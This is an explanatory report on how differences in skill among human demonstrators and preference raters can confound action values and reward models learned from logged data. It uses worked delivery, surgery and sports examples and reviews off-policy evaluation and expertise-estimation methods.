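# Does annotator skill distort action values learned from human demonstrations and preference labels?

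## What are action values, and how could an annotator's skill confound them?

Many machine-learning systems learn from training data supplied by people, who are called annotators. Demonstrators are annotators who perform a task, such as driving a car, steering a robot arm or treating a patient, while a computer records their actions and the results. Raters are annotators who compare two outputs, such as two answers from a language model, and pick the better one.

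Annotators differ in skill, but a learning algorithm usually has only the data they produce. It can therefore credit an action with a good result that came from the annotator's skill. Statisticians call this confounding, and they have worried about it for decades in medicine, where good doctors and good treatments tend to occur together.

### Two kinds of data

A demonstration log is a table in which each row holds a state (the situation the person faced), the action they took, a reward (a number that scores the immediate result) and the next state. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) uses rows like these, but with costs instead of rewards. Its rows don't record who acted. The data may come from several sources with different habits, and the paper represents all of those habits with a single symbol. Other logs include a name or ID number for each demonstrator.

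A preference label consists of a prompt, two responses and a choice, sometimes with the rater's ID. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that a current source is worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The printed example doesn't identify the rater, so a reader can't tell whether they follow South African politics or just liked the longer, more careful reply.

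### Action values and policies

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For every state, it gives the probability of each available action. An action value is the expected total reward after taking a given action in a given state and then following a stated policy. For a policy π, that is

Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, take a, then follow π ]

where E means an average over everything chance might bring, r₀ is the reward straight after the action, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The policy is an essential part of the definition, since the same opening move is worth more if someone competent plays the rest of the game.

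*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) illustrates the definition with a toy model of hockey. Suppose a healthy player is close to the goal and the goalie is injured. A shot always scores in this situation, so shooting has an action value of 1, counting a goal as 1 with no discounting. A pass scores nothing by itself, but it has an action value of 1/2 because the team keeps the puck near the goal half the time afterward, and the player's policy is to shoot whenever healthy and close.

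Two policies matter when the data have already been collected. The behaviour policy is the rule that produced the logged actions. It is usually unknown, and if many demonstrators contributed to the log, it is a blend of their habits. The target policy is the one whose value we want to know. Off-policy evaluation estimates that value from data that other policies produced. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, gives the example of a doctor who wants to assess a new treatment but uses past records because a randomised trial might be too expensive, too slow or unethical.

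### Evaluating a policy from someone else's log

One approach, importance weighting, keeps the logged results but counts some of them more heavily than others. If the target policy would take an action 80% of the time in some state, and the behaviour policy took it 20% of the time, each logged result of that action counts four times over. For a whole trajectory (the full sequence of states, actions and rewards from start to finish) the ratios multiply:

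V(π) = E[ w₀ · w₁ · … · wₙ · G ], with wₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

V(π) is the value of the target policy, b is the behaviour policy, G is the total discounted reward of a logged trajectory, and the average runs over the log. The denominator is the logged action's propensity, the probability that the behaviour policy gave to it. The method needs overlap, which means that every action the target policy might take must have had some chance of appearing in the log. If the analysis distinguishes kinds of annotator, each of those actions must have had some chance of appearing for every kind. Multiplying the ratios is also a problem, because ten steps with a ratio of 2 give a trajectory a weight of 1,024, and a few such trajectories can dominate the estimate.

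An analyst who doesn't know the behaviour policy can estimate it by counting how often each action follows each state. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, prove that for the basic form of importance sampling, estimated propensities do at least as well as the true ones in large samples, and usually better, though they add some bias in small ones. But their proof assumes that the logged actions depended only on the recorded states.

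Fitted Q-evaluation, which Le and colleagues introduced, does without propensities and learns the action value by repeated regression. It starts from an arbitrary guess, Q₀. For each row of the log, the algorithm computes a target: the logged reward, plus the discounted value that the current guess gives to the next state if the target policy picks the next action. It then fits a new function to those targets and starts again:

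Qₖ = the function f that minimises the average of ( f(s, a) − [ r + γ Qₖ₋₁(s′, π(s′)) ] )² over the log

where s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the target policy's action there. After enough rounds, the policy's value can be read off at the starting states. The usual trade-off is that importance weighting is unbiased but varies a lot from sample to sample, while regression is steadier but can be biased. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two, and they converge on the right answer if either ingredient is right.

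All of this assumes no unmeasured confounding. Taufiq explains that under this assumption, the person's choice may depend only on the recorded context and on unrelated randomness, such as a coin toss. In a hospital, the data would have to contain everything clinicians used to choose a treatment. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) remark in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that researchers often leave the assumption unstated, and that it almost always fails when the behaviour policy is unknown. Doctors look at their patients and talk to them, and little of this reaches the electronic record. In *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) also doubt that the assumption holds in observational data, although they add that the record may still contain most of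 what drove the choice.

### Seeing an action and setting it

A confounder is a variable that affects both which action occurs and the result recorded for it. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of unrecorded road or weather conditions. Ice makes drivers brake and also makes them crash, so a log that omits the weather could make braking look dangerous.

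Skill can confound in the same way as the ice, for example in surgery. *What every urologist should know about surgical trials Part I* points out that surgeons tend to stick to the operation they know best. Patients of more experienced surgeons can also expect better outcomes, according to *All-arthroscopic versus mini-open repair of small or moderate-sized rotator cuff tears*, the protocol for a trial of two shoulder operations. So a surgeon's experience can affect both the choice of operation and the result.

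Suppose veteran surgeons perform half of a hospital's operations and succeed 90% of the time, whether they use keyhole or open surgery. Beginners perform the other half and succeed 60% of the time with either technique. Both groups see similar patients, but veterans choose keyhole surgery in 80% of their cases and beginners in 20% of theirs. The hospital's log would show an 84% success rate for keyhole surgery and 66% for open surgery, even though the technique makes no difference to any surgeon's chance of success.

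The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation that distinguishes the two ideas. The expression p(y | x, a) is the probability of result y among cases with circumstances x in which people happened to take action a, while p(y | x, do(a)) is the probability of y in those circumstances if someone intervened to make the action a, regardless of what the person on the spot would have chosen. If y is a successful operation and the log doesn't record who operated, the first probability is 84% for keyhole surgery and 66% for open surgery, while the second is 75% for both.

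Neither method of off-policy evaluation fixes this. Suppose the target policy is "always use keyhole surgery". Half of the logged operations were keyhole, so importance weighting counts each of those twice, ignores the others, and gives an estimate of 84%. Fitted Q-evaluation has only one step here, so it fits the average result of the keyhole operations, which is also 84%. A bigger log would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the error. Namkoong and colleagues state more generally that neither a model of outcomes nor importance weights can correct for a hidden confounder. *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) extends this conclusion to methods that combine the two.

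Whether a variable is a confounder depends on what the learner can observe. Schulte and Poupart give the example of a hockey player who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. The coach can see where the player is but doesn't know about injuries. If the coach sees a shot from close range, the player must be healthy, and the chance of a goal is 1/2 (it depends on whether the goalie is healthy). If the coach orders a shot from the same spot, the player may be injured, and the chance falls to 1/4. For a player who knows they are healthy, the chance is 1/2 either way. In general, observing an action and setting it give the same outcome probabilities whenever the learner observes all the direct causes of the action.

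Schulte and Poupart conclude that a system that learns from its own trial and error is mostly safe from confounding, while one that learns from someone else's log is at risk. They make an exception for settings where nothing is hidden, and mention the records of master games used in the first phase of training AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The exception seems a little too broad where skill is concerned. Although the whole Go board is visible, the players' strength is not, and a master who finds a good move also tends to play the rest of the game well.

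### From preference labels to reward models

Preference labels contain no rewards, only choices. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward, r, and that the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference in reward. With x for the prompt and a₁ and a₂ for the two responses,

p(a₁ preferred to a₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[ r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂) ]))

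If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The better response's chance rises to 73% if its reward is one point higher and to 88% if it is two points higher.

A reward model is trained on preference labels to score outputs. Developers typically build one by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with a small layer that outputs a single number. They then train the whole model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Liu and colleagues point out that if the model's internal features stay fixed, this amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The scores then serve as rewards in a further round of training, which makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

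For a single response, the reward model serves as an action value, with the prompt x as the state and the entire response a as the action. In Nathan Lambert's textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one prompt and one response form a complete episode, so the response doesn't affect the next prompt, and there is usually no discounting. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) likewise treats a full response as one action with an immediate reward. The sum of rewards that defines an action value then has only one term, so Q(x, a) = r(x, a).

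The scores don't match action values perfectly. In a conversation with several turns, an early response affects what comes later, so its action value must also include later rewards. The scores can rank responses to the same prompt, but they have no absolute meaning, because adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would leave the predicted choices unchanged.

The annotator's role is a bigger difference when considering skill. Demonstrators choose an action and carry it out, and the reward then depends on what happens in the world. Raters usually choose neither the prompt nor the responses, and the recorded result is their own judgement. The formula above has one reward function for everybody and no term for how closely a particular rater's choices follow it. A rater can be careless, or wrong in a consistent direction, without any confounding.

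Confounding can still occur when people rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) warn in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They treat the prompt and the two responses as something like a medical treatment, and the label as its outcome. Assuming no unmeasured confounding then means assuming that who judges is unrelated to what they judge. In their example, this assumption can fail because medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and are also the people most inclined to like such answers.

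The questions to settle are whether an annotator's skill biases what a system learns from the data they supply, and whether the corrections that statisticians built for logged actions still work when the annotators are raters.

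## When does a demonstrator's skill bias an action value, and when is it harmless?

In the earlier example, each surgeon did equally well with either technique, but the pooled log still showed a gap between the two. A pooled log can also make the worse of two actions look better. Suppose a delivery firm logs 1,000 trips, half driven by experts and half by novices, without recording who drove. On each trip the driver chooses between a shortcut and a safe route, and the trip succeeds if the parcel arrives intact and on time. Experts take the shortcut on 80% of their trips and novices on 10% of theirs.

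| Successful trips | Shortcut | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 360 of 400 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Novices | 20 of 50 (40%) | 270 of 450 (60%) |
| Pooled log | 380 of 450 (84%) | 365 of 550 (66%) |
| Average driver (half expert, half novice) | 65% | 77.5% |

The safe route is better for both experts and novices, but the shortcut looks 18 points better in the pooled log. If the firm relied on the log and sent everyone by the shortcut, it would lose 350 of every 1,000 parcels, compared with 225 if it sent everyone by the safe route.

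The trouble is that an action gives away something about the person who took it. Experts drove half of all trips, but they drove 89% of the shortcut trips and only 18% of the safe ones. Liao and colleagues describe the mechanism in general terms: picking out the rows with a given action changes the mix of the hidden variable among them, so p(u | x, a) differs from p(u | x). Here u is skill. With two groups of drivers, the size of the error follows directly:

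error = (share of experts among rows with the action − share of experts overall) × (expert success rate − novice success rate with that action)

For the shortcut, this is 39% of 50 points, so the value from the log is about 19 points too high. For the safe route, it is −32% of 35 points, so the value is about 11 points too low.

If either factor is zero, the error is zero. Had experts taken the shortcut on 10% of their trips, as novices do, the log would have shown the average driver's success rates, 65% for the shortcut and 77.5% for the other route, even though experts would still have been much better drivers. Different habits also cause no error if both groups succeed equally often on each route. Even when the values are wrong, the ranking can be right. With novices at 10%, the shortcut looks better in the log only once experts take it on a little over a quarter of their trips. If the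 habits were swapped, so that novices took the shortcut more often, the routes would be ranked correctly, but the gap between them would be 43 points instead of the average driver's 12.5.

*Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit, 2024) gives a more extreme example, with one state and two actions. The better action succeeds 42% of the time on average and the worse one 28%, but in the log, their success rates are 25% and 33%. This is because the demonstrator knew a hidden fact and always took the better action when the odds were poor and the worse one when they were good. The example also lacks overlap, since each action occurs under only one value of the hidden fact. In the delivery log, both groups use both routes, so an analyst who knew who drove could compare the routes within each group.

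None of this has said how experts manage to succeed more often, and that decides which learning methods go wrong.

### When skill works through later recorded actions

Experts may do better because they make better choices further along the road, and the log may contain those choices. A learner can still waste them. A common method takes each row and fits a function to the whole return, meaning the total reward from that row to the end of the trajectory. (This is also called Monte Carlo estimation.) If G is the whole return and h is the demonstrator, then

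E[ G | s, a ] = Σₕ P(h | s, a) · E[ G | s, a, h ] = Σₕ P(h | s, a) · Qₕ(s, a)

The first step just sorts the rows by person. In the second, Qₕ(s, a) is the action value when person h takes action a and then carries on in their own way. That step assumes that each person keeps to one policy throughout and that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. Bayes' rule gives the weights:

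P(h | s, a) = P(h | s) · βₕ(a | s) / Σⱼ P(j | s) · βⱼ(a | s)

where βₕ is person h's own behaviour policy. So regression on whole returns gives a mixture of the demonstrators' action values, and the mixture changes from one action to the next. The shortcut's value is eight parts expert to one part novice, while the safe route's is two parts expert to nine parts novice.

The closest published version of this formula is in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025). Its result is about predicting future states rather than rewards, but it carries over because rewards attach to states. When several policies produced the data, sampling from whole trajectories gives an average of each policy's own future states, while learning one step at a time gives the future states of the averaged policy.

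One-step learning, or temporal-difference learning, includes the fitted Q-evaluation of the previous section. Its target, r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), takes only the reward and the next state from the log, and the learner's own policy π supplies the next action. The logged rewards and next states have the distribution

P(r, s′ | s, a) = Σₕ P(h | s, a) · P(r, s′ | s, a, h)

If the state is complete, the same action in the same state has the same immediate consequences whoever takes it. The last factor is then the same for every demonstrator, and since the weights add up to one, the demonstrator drops out of the equation.

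We can illustrate this by splitting each delivery into two recorded steps. The shortcut leads to a bridge and the safe route leads to a roundabout. At each, one move always delivers the parcel and the other always loses it. Experts make the right move 90% of the time at the bridge and 95% at the roundabout, while novices do so 40% and 60% of the time, respectively. The counts in the table above stay the same, so regression on whole returns still gives 84% for the shortcut and 66% for the safe route.

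One-step learning first works out that the right move is worth 1 and the wrong move 0 at both places, which holds for experts and novices alike. The value of each route then depends on what the learner would do when it got there:

| Learner's policy at the bridge or roundabout | Shortcut | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Always the right move | 100% | 100% |
| Chooses like an expert | 90% | 95% |
| Chooses like a novice | 40% | 60% |
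| Expert or novice, by coin toss | 65% | 77.5% |
| Copies the average logged move | 84% | 66% |

The last row shows that working one step at a time isn't enough to remove the bias. Most of the drivers who reached the bridge were experts, so the average move there was good, and a learner that plugs in the average logged move brings the bias back. Plugging in the learner's own policy fixes this, but it also requires overlap. If every driver had blundered at the bridge, no method could have learned from the log that the other move works.

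The averaged policy differs from the average of policies when different people's trajectories pass through the same state. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, assume that each trajectory has a fixed hidden context, such as which user was acting, that the log doesn't record. In their five-state example, one demonstrator goes from state 2 through state 3 to state 5, and another goes from state 1 through state 3 to state 4. Nobody goes from 2 to 4. If state 4 gives a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, the value of starting in state 2 is 0 when estimated from whole returns. Under the averaged policy, which goes from state 3 to state 4 half the time, the value is 1/2. A learner that always goes from 3 to 4 would get 1. The logged rows contain enough information to calculate these last two values without knowing who produced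 them, but the estimate from whole returns would stay at 0 even with infinitely many more trajectories from the same two people.

Ghugare and colleagues tested the idea in simulated mazes where different policies had collected data in different regions. Methods that imitate actions labelled with the outcome that followed mostly failed to get from one region to another. For one of these methods, neither ten times more data nor a deeper network helped much.

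Whole-return learning sometimes works better than the theory suggests. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, found that Monte Carlo methods can also join up pieces of different trajectories when a neural network generalises between similar states. One-step methods can also be unstable when they learn only from a fixed log. In one comparison by Lawson and colleagues on simulated navigation, two one-step methods averaged 17% and 10% success, against 34% for imitation helped by whole-trajectory predictions. In another, a hierarchical one-step method did better, by 63% to 45%. These results concern finding routes, though, and there is no obvious reason why generalising well across similar states would remove the bias that arises when demonstrators of different skill take different actions.

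Robot developers still use whole returns. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot-control model that folds laundry and makes espresso. Its value function learns from the whole returns of human demonstrations and, in later rounds, of the robot's own attempts and human corrections. The developers acknowledge that its estimates drift towards a weighted combination of the demonstrators' returns and the robot's. They call the method less optimal than a Q-function that can evaluate other policies, but simple and very reliable.

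Their system then measures how much the estimated value rises after an action and trains the robot to favour actions with a large rise. In the delivery log, the value is 74.5% at the start, 84% at the bridge and 66% at the roundabout, so the system would count the shortcut as an improvement and the safe route as a mistake.

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the recipe for humanoid robots in shops. It subtracts one point for each step before success, so if one operator needs 50 more steps from a given camera view and another needs 20, they contribute returns of −50 and −20. The value function takes only camera images and a text instruction as input, so it learns a blend of the two returns unless the images show who is operating the robot.

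### When skill changes results without appearing in the log

Now suppose that the drivers who reach the bridge all log the same action, "drive on". Experts get across 90% of the time and novices 40% because experts steer better, which is a difference in execution skill. The condition that made one-step learning work no longer holds, because the same recorded action in the same recorded state now has different consequences for different people. One-step learning estimates that "drive on" at the bridge succeeds 84% of the time, passes that figure back to the start, and recommends the shortcut. Dividing the trip into more steps wouldn't help unless the extra rows recorded the steering.

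Zhu, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data*, prove that with a hidden confounder, the logged probabilities of the next state and reward differ from those the learner will face. Standard deep Q-learning then optimizes its policy for the wrong probabilities. Their correction reweights the logged data using a recorded intermediate event that carries the action's effect, such as the dose a patient actually took after a doctor prescribed one. The hidden variable must not directly affect that event. This condition is hard to meet for execution skill, because the obvious intermediate event is how well the person carried out the action, which depends directly on skill.

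Whether skill is hidden depends partly on what the log counts as an action. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, separate the skill of choosing a target from the skill of hitting it. In their model, a person aims at a, a random error ε shifts the result, and the expected reward is

V(a, σ) = E[ R(s, a + ε) ], with ε drawn from the error distribution for execution skill σ

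A demonstrator's skill can bias an action value when the log records the intended action rather than the executed one. In darts, if the log records where each dart landed, skill doesn't bias the estimated value of a landing spot, because a dart in the bullseye scores the same for everybody. If the log records where the player aimed, the bullseye's estimated value depends on who was aiming at it. Similarly, when a robot's log records every motor command, a novice's clumsy grasp appears as a different series of actions, which one-step learning can handle. When the log records only "pick up cup", the clumsiness affects the result but doesn't appear in the recorded action.

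D4RL, a popular benchmark of logged robot simulations, includes data from policies of very different ability, some of it mixed together. Linial and colleagues point out that these datasets contain no hidden confounding, because the simulated robots acted on the same observations that went into the log. To create confounding, Linial and colleagues had to add noise to the recorded observations or delete part of them. A method that copes well with the original mixtures may therefore still fail when execution skill is hidden.

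In football (soccer), the skill of the players who take the shots can bias estimates of what a shot is worth. Analysts use "expected goals" models to estimate a shot's chance of scoring from its position and other details, and many people read the result as an average player's chance. Davis and Robberechts (2024), in *Biases in Expected Goals Models Confound Finishing Ability*, point out that good finishers take a disproportionate number of the shots. In one experiment, they trained a model on about 43,000 shots by players other than Lionel Messi, then added 4,000 simulated shots by a finisher 25% better than average. Messi's tally of goals above expectation fell from 127.6 to 120.8 because the model's estimate of what a shot was worth had risen. Davis and Robberechts calculate that the usual kind of model understates Messi's tally by 17%.

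*Kicking for Goal or Touch?* (2025), a rugby study, compares kicking for points after a penalty with kicking the ball out of play to restart closer to the opponents' try line. Stronger teams take a disproportionate share of the restarts close to the line, so the estimated value of those restarts may be too high for an ordinary team. The study doesn't quantify any such bias.

Private information has the same effect as execution skill, and the two probably go together, since experienced people notice more. Fourth down in American football is an unusually well-measured example. A team can kick the ball or "go for it", which means trying to gain the remaining distance and keep possession. Analysts had long argued that teams should go for it more often. Lopez (2019), in *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior*, noticed that the usual data recorded the remaining distance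 too coarsely, since "fourth and 1" could mean anything from a few inches to almost two yards. Coaches, who could see the difference, went for it about 70% of the time with inches to go, where the success rate was about 79%, and about 30% of the time at the long end of the category, where it was about 55%.

Using the old distance categories, Lopez estimated that a bolder strategy would gain a team 0.35 wins a year. With exact distances from electronic tracking data, the estimate fell to 0.22. The estimate was still positive, but nearly 40% of the apparent benefit had come from comparing easier attempts with harder ones.

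Adjusting for the variables in the old data could make the comparison less fair. On fourth and 1, teams that went for it were on average 0.28 yards closer to a first down than teams that didn't. Lopez then compared teams that looked equally likely to go for it according to a model with 17 recorded variables. Among teams that looked unlikely to go for it, those that did were more than half a yard closer than those that didn't. When someone takes an action that looks unlikely from the recorded variables, they may well have had a good reason that wasn't recorded.

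Private information can change at every step, whereas skill mostly stays the same. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) draws a new hidden variable at each step, which affects the demonstrator's action, the reward and the next state. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) also studies persistent confounders, which stay fixed throughout a trajectory. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, its methods for persistent confounders did significantly better than ordinary fitted Q-evaluation. Persistent confounders model skill better over a short task, but fatigue and practice can change execution skill over a longer one.

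### When skill changes only which states appear

Demonstrators of different skill reach different states. Expert drivers may never skid, in which case a log of their trips has no examples of recovering from a skid, even if it includes everything they saw and did. Novices may never reach the later stages of a difficult task. If a recorded action has the same consequences whoever takes it, this difference doesn't bias the action values of the states that do appear. Other states have little or no data, so their estimated action values are guesses.

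*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) treats confounding as a separate source of error from covariate shift (a mismatch between the situations in the log and those the learner will meet) and from overestimated values. More logged data can reduce the error from poor coverage, but not the error from confounding. If the true chance of recovering from a skid is 50%, four logged skids give an estimate with a standard error of 25 percentage points, and 400 give one of 2.5 points, regardless of who skidded. The delivery log would still show 84% for the shortcut after a million trips. Poor coverage can still do damage, since a learner may choose an untried action if it guesses too high a value for it.

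The two problems occur together when skill affects both who reaches a state and how well they do from there. Brill, Yee and colleagues (2024), in *Moving from Machine Learning to Statistics*, examined "expected points" in American football, the average number of points that follow from a given situation. They sorted teams by the bookmakers' forecast for each game. Good teams ran 32% of all plays and bad teams 26%, and good teams scored 0.7 more points per possession. The usual models leave out team quality, so they estimate the value of a situation for a team drawn at random from the plays, which tends to be better than the average team. In the mixture formula, this effect comes from P(h | s), the mix of people who reach a state. The values describe the people who tend to reach the state, even if everyone who does so chooses between the actions in the same way.

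Brill and colleagues add that weighting every possession equally, instead of every play, avoids giving good teams extra weight, because possessions alternate between teams. In robot demonstrations, the extra weight could easily go to less skilled demonstrators instead. If a slow novice takes twice as many steps as an expert, the novice's demonstration produces twice as many rows, and a regression that treats all rows equally gives it twice the weight.

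### Whose action value?

The figures of 65% and 77.5% are the two routes' values for a driver drawn at random from this particular firm, so they are not fixed true values against which to measure the error in the log's 84% and 66%. If the firm hired more novices until they drove 80% of the trips, the averages would drop to 50% and 67%, even though the roads and each person's driving stayed the same.

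When skill affects the data only through the recorded actions, the value to estimate is the target policy's. That policy specifies what the learner will do at each step, and its action value doesn't depend on who supplied the log. With execution skill, which is how well someone carries out an intended action, it is unclear whose value to estimate, because the policy can choose a shortcut but the outcome depends on who, or what, is steering. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald note that one could build execution error into the environment, and then each person would face a different environment.

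The pool average can even rank the wrong action first. If the experts' success rate on the shortcut rises from 90% to 98% and nothing else changes, the pool averages become 69% for the shortcut and 77.5% for the safe route. An analyst who had removed the confounding perfectly would therefore recommend the safe route. But a learner that drives like an expert would do better on the shortcut, succeeding 98% of the time compared with 95% on the safe route. The success rates in the confounded log are also higher for the shortcut, at 92% compared with 66%, but they match the right choice for this learner only by accident.

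Different users of the same log may reasonably want different values from it. Brill and colleagues rate players against values for evenly matched, average teams, which they get by including team quality in the model and setting it to average. A coach deciding whether to go for it on fourth down needs the value for the team on the field. Davis and Robberechts adjust their model to be accurate within chosen groups of players, which lets them compare Messi with a specific group. They find that his goals above expectation are 27% higher than those of a typical elite attacker who shoots a lot.

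A robot that learns from people has its own execution skill, which may differ from that of everyone in the log. If its success rates lay on a straight line between the novices' and the experts', the safe route would be the better choice at every point on the line under the original figures. If the experts instead succeeded on the shortcut 98% of the time, the best choice would switch to the shortcut about 87% of the way from novice to expert. The robot's success rates may not follow that line, however, because it might hold a steadier course than any expert but still miss ice that a novice would notice. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald leave for further research the question of how an agent with one level of execution skill can use a strategy developed for another.

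## What happens in practice when models learn from demonstrators of mixed skill?

A model trained on mixed demonstrators can do badly even without confounding, because it may copy bad actions or lack information the demonstrators had. Experiments on robots and simulated agents mostly concern these two problems. The best evidence on whether skill distorts action values comes from football.

### Copying good and bad actions alike

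The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the demonstrator's next action from the current state and then uses those predictions to act. On a pooled log, the model learns the average of everyone's habits, so one trained on the delivery firm's log would take the shortcut on 45% of trips. Cloning ignores results, so it can't attribute to the shortcut good results that came from the experts' skill, but it does copy the novices' mistakes.

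Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, tried to separate good actions from bad ones without using ratings or rewards. Their method, ILEED, only needs to know who produced each demonstration. It gives demonstrator i a list of numbers, ωᵢ, for their ability at several unnamed skills, and gives each state a matching list, f(s), for how much that state calls on each skill. The two lists determine the person's expertise in that state, on a scale from 0 to 1:

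ρᵢ(s) = logistic( f(s) · ωᵢ )

The model then assumes that the person follows the best policy, π*, with probability ρ and otherwise picks one of the |A| available actions at random:

πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|

If there are four actions and one is clearly best, a demonstrator with an expertise of 0.8 picks it 85% of the time, and one with an expertise of 0.2 picks it 40% of the time. For continuous actions, such as arm movements, lower expertise means a wider scatter around the best movement. Training fits the policy, each demonstrator's expertise and the state descriptions together to make the logged actions as probable as possible. Demonstrators whose actions fit a consistent policy get high expertise estimates, and their actions then have more weight in estimating that policy.

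A model can fit the demonstrations well and still estimate the demonstrators' skill incorrectly, because skilled people following a policy that varies its actions can produce the same log as less skilled people following a more consistent one. Beliaev and colleagues prove that their method can distinguish these cases if f(s) is known and the skills needed in different states overlap in a suitable way.

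ILEED outperformed the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and by up to 60%. In a simulated grid world with obstacles, when nine of the ten demonstrators acted almost at random, ILEED scored 0.91 out of 1 and cloning scored 0.18. But when all ten demonstrators were 99% competent, ILEED still scored 0.94 and cloning only 0.63, so part of ILEED's advantage did not come from handling mixed skill.

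Letting expertise vary by state made no improvement in three of the four experiments. In the fourth, three simulated demonstrators had each mastered one of three tasks and almost always acted at random in the other two. The learned policy averaged 0.70 over the three tasks, while the best demonstrator averaged 0.44. When all three demonstrators had mastered all three tasks, the learned policy scored 0.89, slightly below the demonstrators' 0.94.

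What counts as a bad action also depends on what the demonstrator wants. A driver who takes a detour may have made a mistake or may prefer quiet roads. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) therefore estimates a person's goals and expertise together. In its simulations, the errors were on average about a hundred times smaller than when a robot began with wrong assumptions about the person.

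Real novices tend to make particular mistakes rather than choose at random. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by assuming one good policy and one poor policy, which each demonstrator mixes in their own proportions. A demonstrator's expertise is the share of their actions that comes from the good policy.

The method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action. If an action mostly comes from people with high expertise, it is probably a good one. Expertise levels are unknown at the start, so the method begins with random guesses, scores every action, re-estimates each person's expertise as the share of their actions that score above one half, and repeats. If everyone ends up with nearly the same estimate, it starts again from new guesses. The method cannot determine from the log which of the two policies is the good one, so an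 expert then judges a few actions to check whether the labels are reversed. One judgement worked about as well as five. Finally, the learner trains in a simulator with the scores as its rewards, while the scoring model keeps updating.

Pan and colleagues tested a method for estimating demonstrators' expertise, using six simulated demonstrators on simulated robots that run, walk or swim. When true expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were off by less than 0.004 on average. When it ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, they were too high, by 0.03 to 0.13 on average depending on the task. On the walking task, the method estimated the weakest demonstrator's expertise at 0.18 instead of 0.05, and the strongest's at 0.29 instead of 0.15. The order was still right, so the method may be better at ranking demonstrators by skill than at determining whether any of them is skilled. Only 43% of the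 actions it labelled as good on that task were good, although practice in the simulator raised this to 92%.

ILEED did poorly in the same tests. On a simulated four-legged robot, with demonstrators' expertise spread widely, it scored 1,428, barely more than cloning's 1,342, while the new method scored 6,085. The comparison is a bit unfair, because only the new method could use the simulator for training. Still, it suggests that ILEED's advantage over cloning may not hold when mistakes are systematic. The new method makes a strong assumption too, that all the demonstrators share the same poor policy. This is wrong when novices make different kinds of mistakes, as nervous and overconfident drivers do.

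None of these methods uses logged rewards, so their results are evidence about imitating bad actions and can't show that action values are confounded.

### Robot operators of graded skill

Beliaev and colleagues also used human data from Robomimic, a collection of robot demonstrations. Six people each gave 50 demonstrations of using a robot arm to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. Robomimic's developers had graded two of the people as "worse", two as "okay" and two as "better". The table gives the success rates of policies learned by three methods. BC-RNN is behavioural cloning with a memory of recent steps, and IRIS is an offline method that also uses the rewards. Beliaev and colleagues copied the figures for both from the original Robomimic study.

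| Operators in the data | Demonstrations | BC-RNN | IRIS | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 100 | 39% | 39% | 47% |
| Okay | 100 | 45% | 42% | 53% |
| Better | 100 | 66% | 60% | 73% |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 55% | 43% | 59% |
| Worse and better | 200 | 73% | 57% | 77% |
| Okay and better | 200 | 74% | 57% | 77% |
| All | 300 | 78% | 53% | 78% |

With the same amount of data, cloning succeeded 66% of the time after learning from the better pair of operators and 39% after learning from the worse pair. Yet adding the worse pair's demonstrations to the better pair's raised the success rate to 73%, presumably because the extra data helped more than the bad actions hurt. Estimating expertise helped with every smaller dataset but made no difference with the full one.

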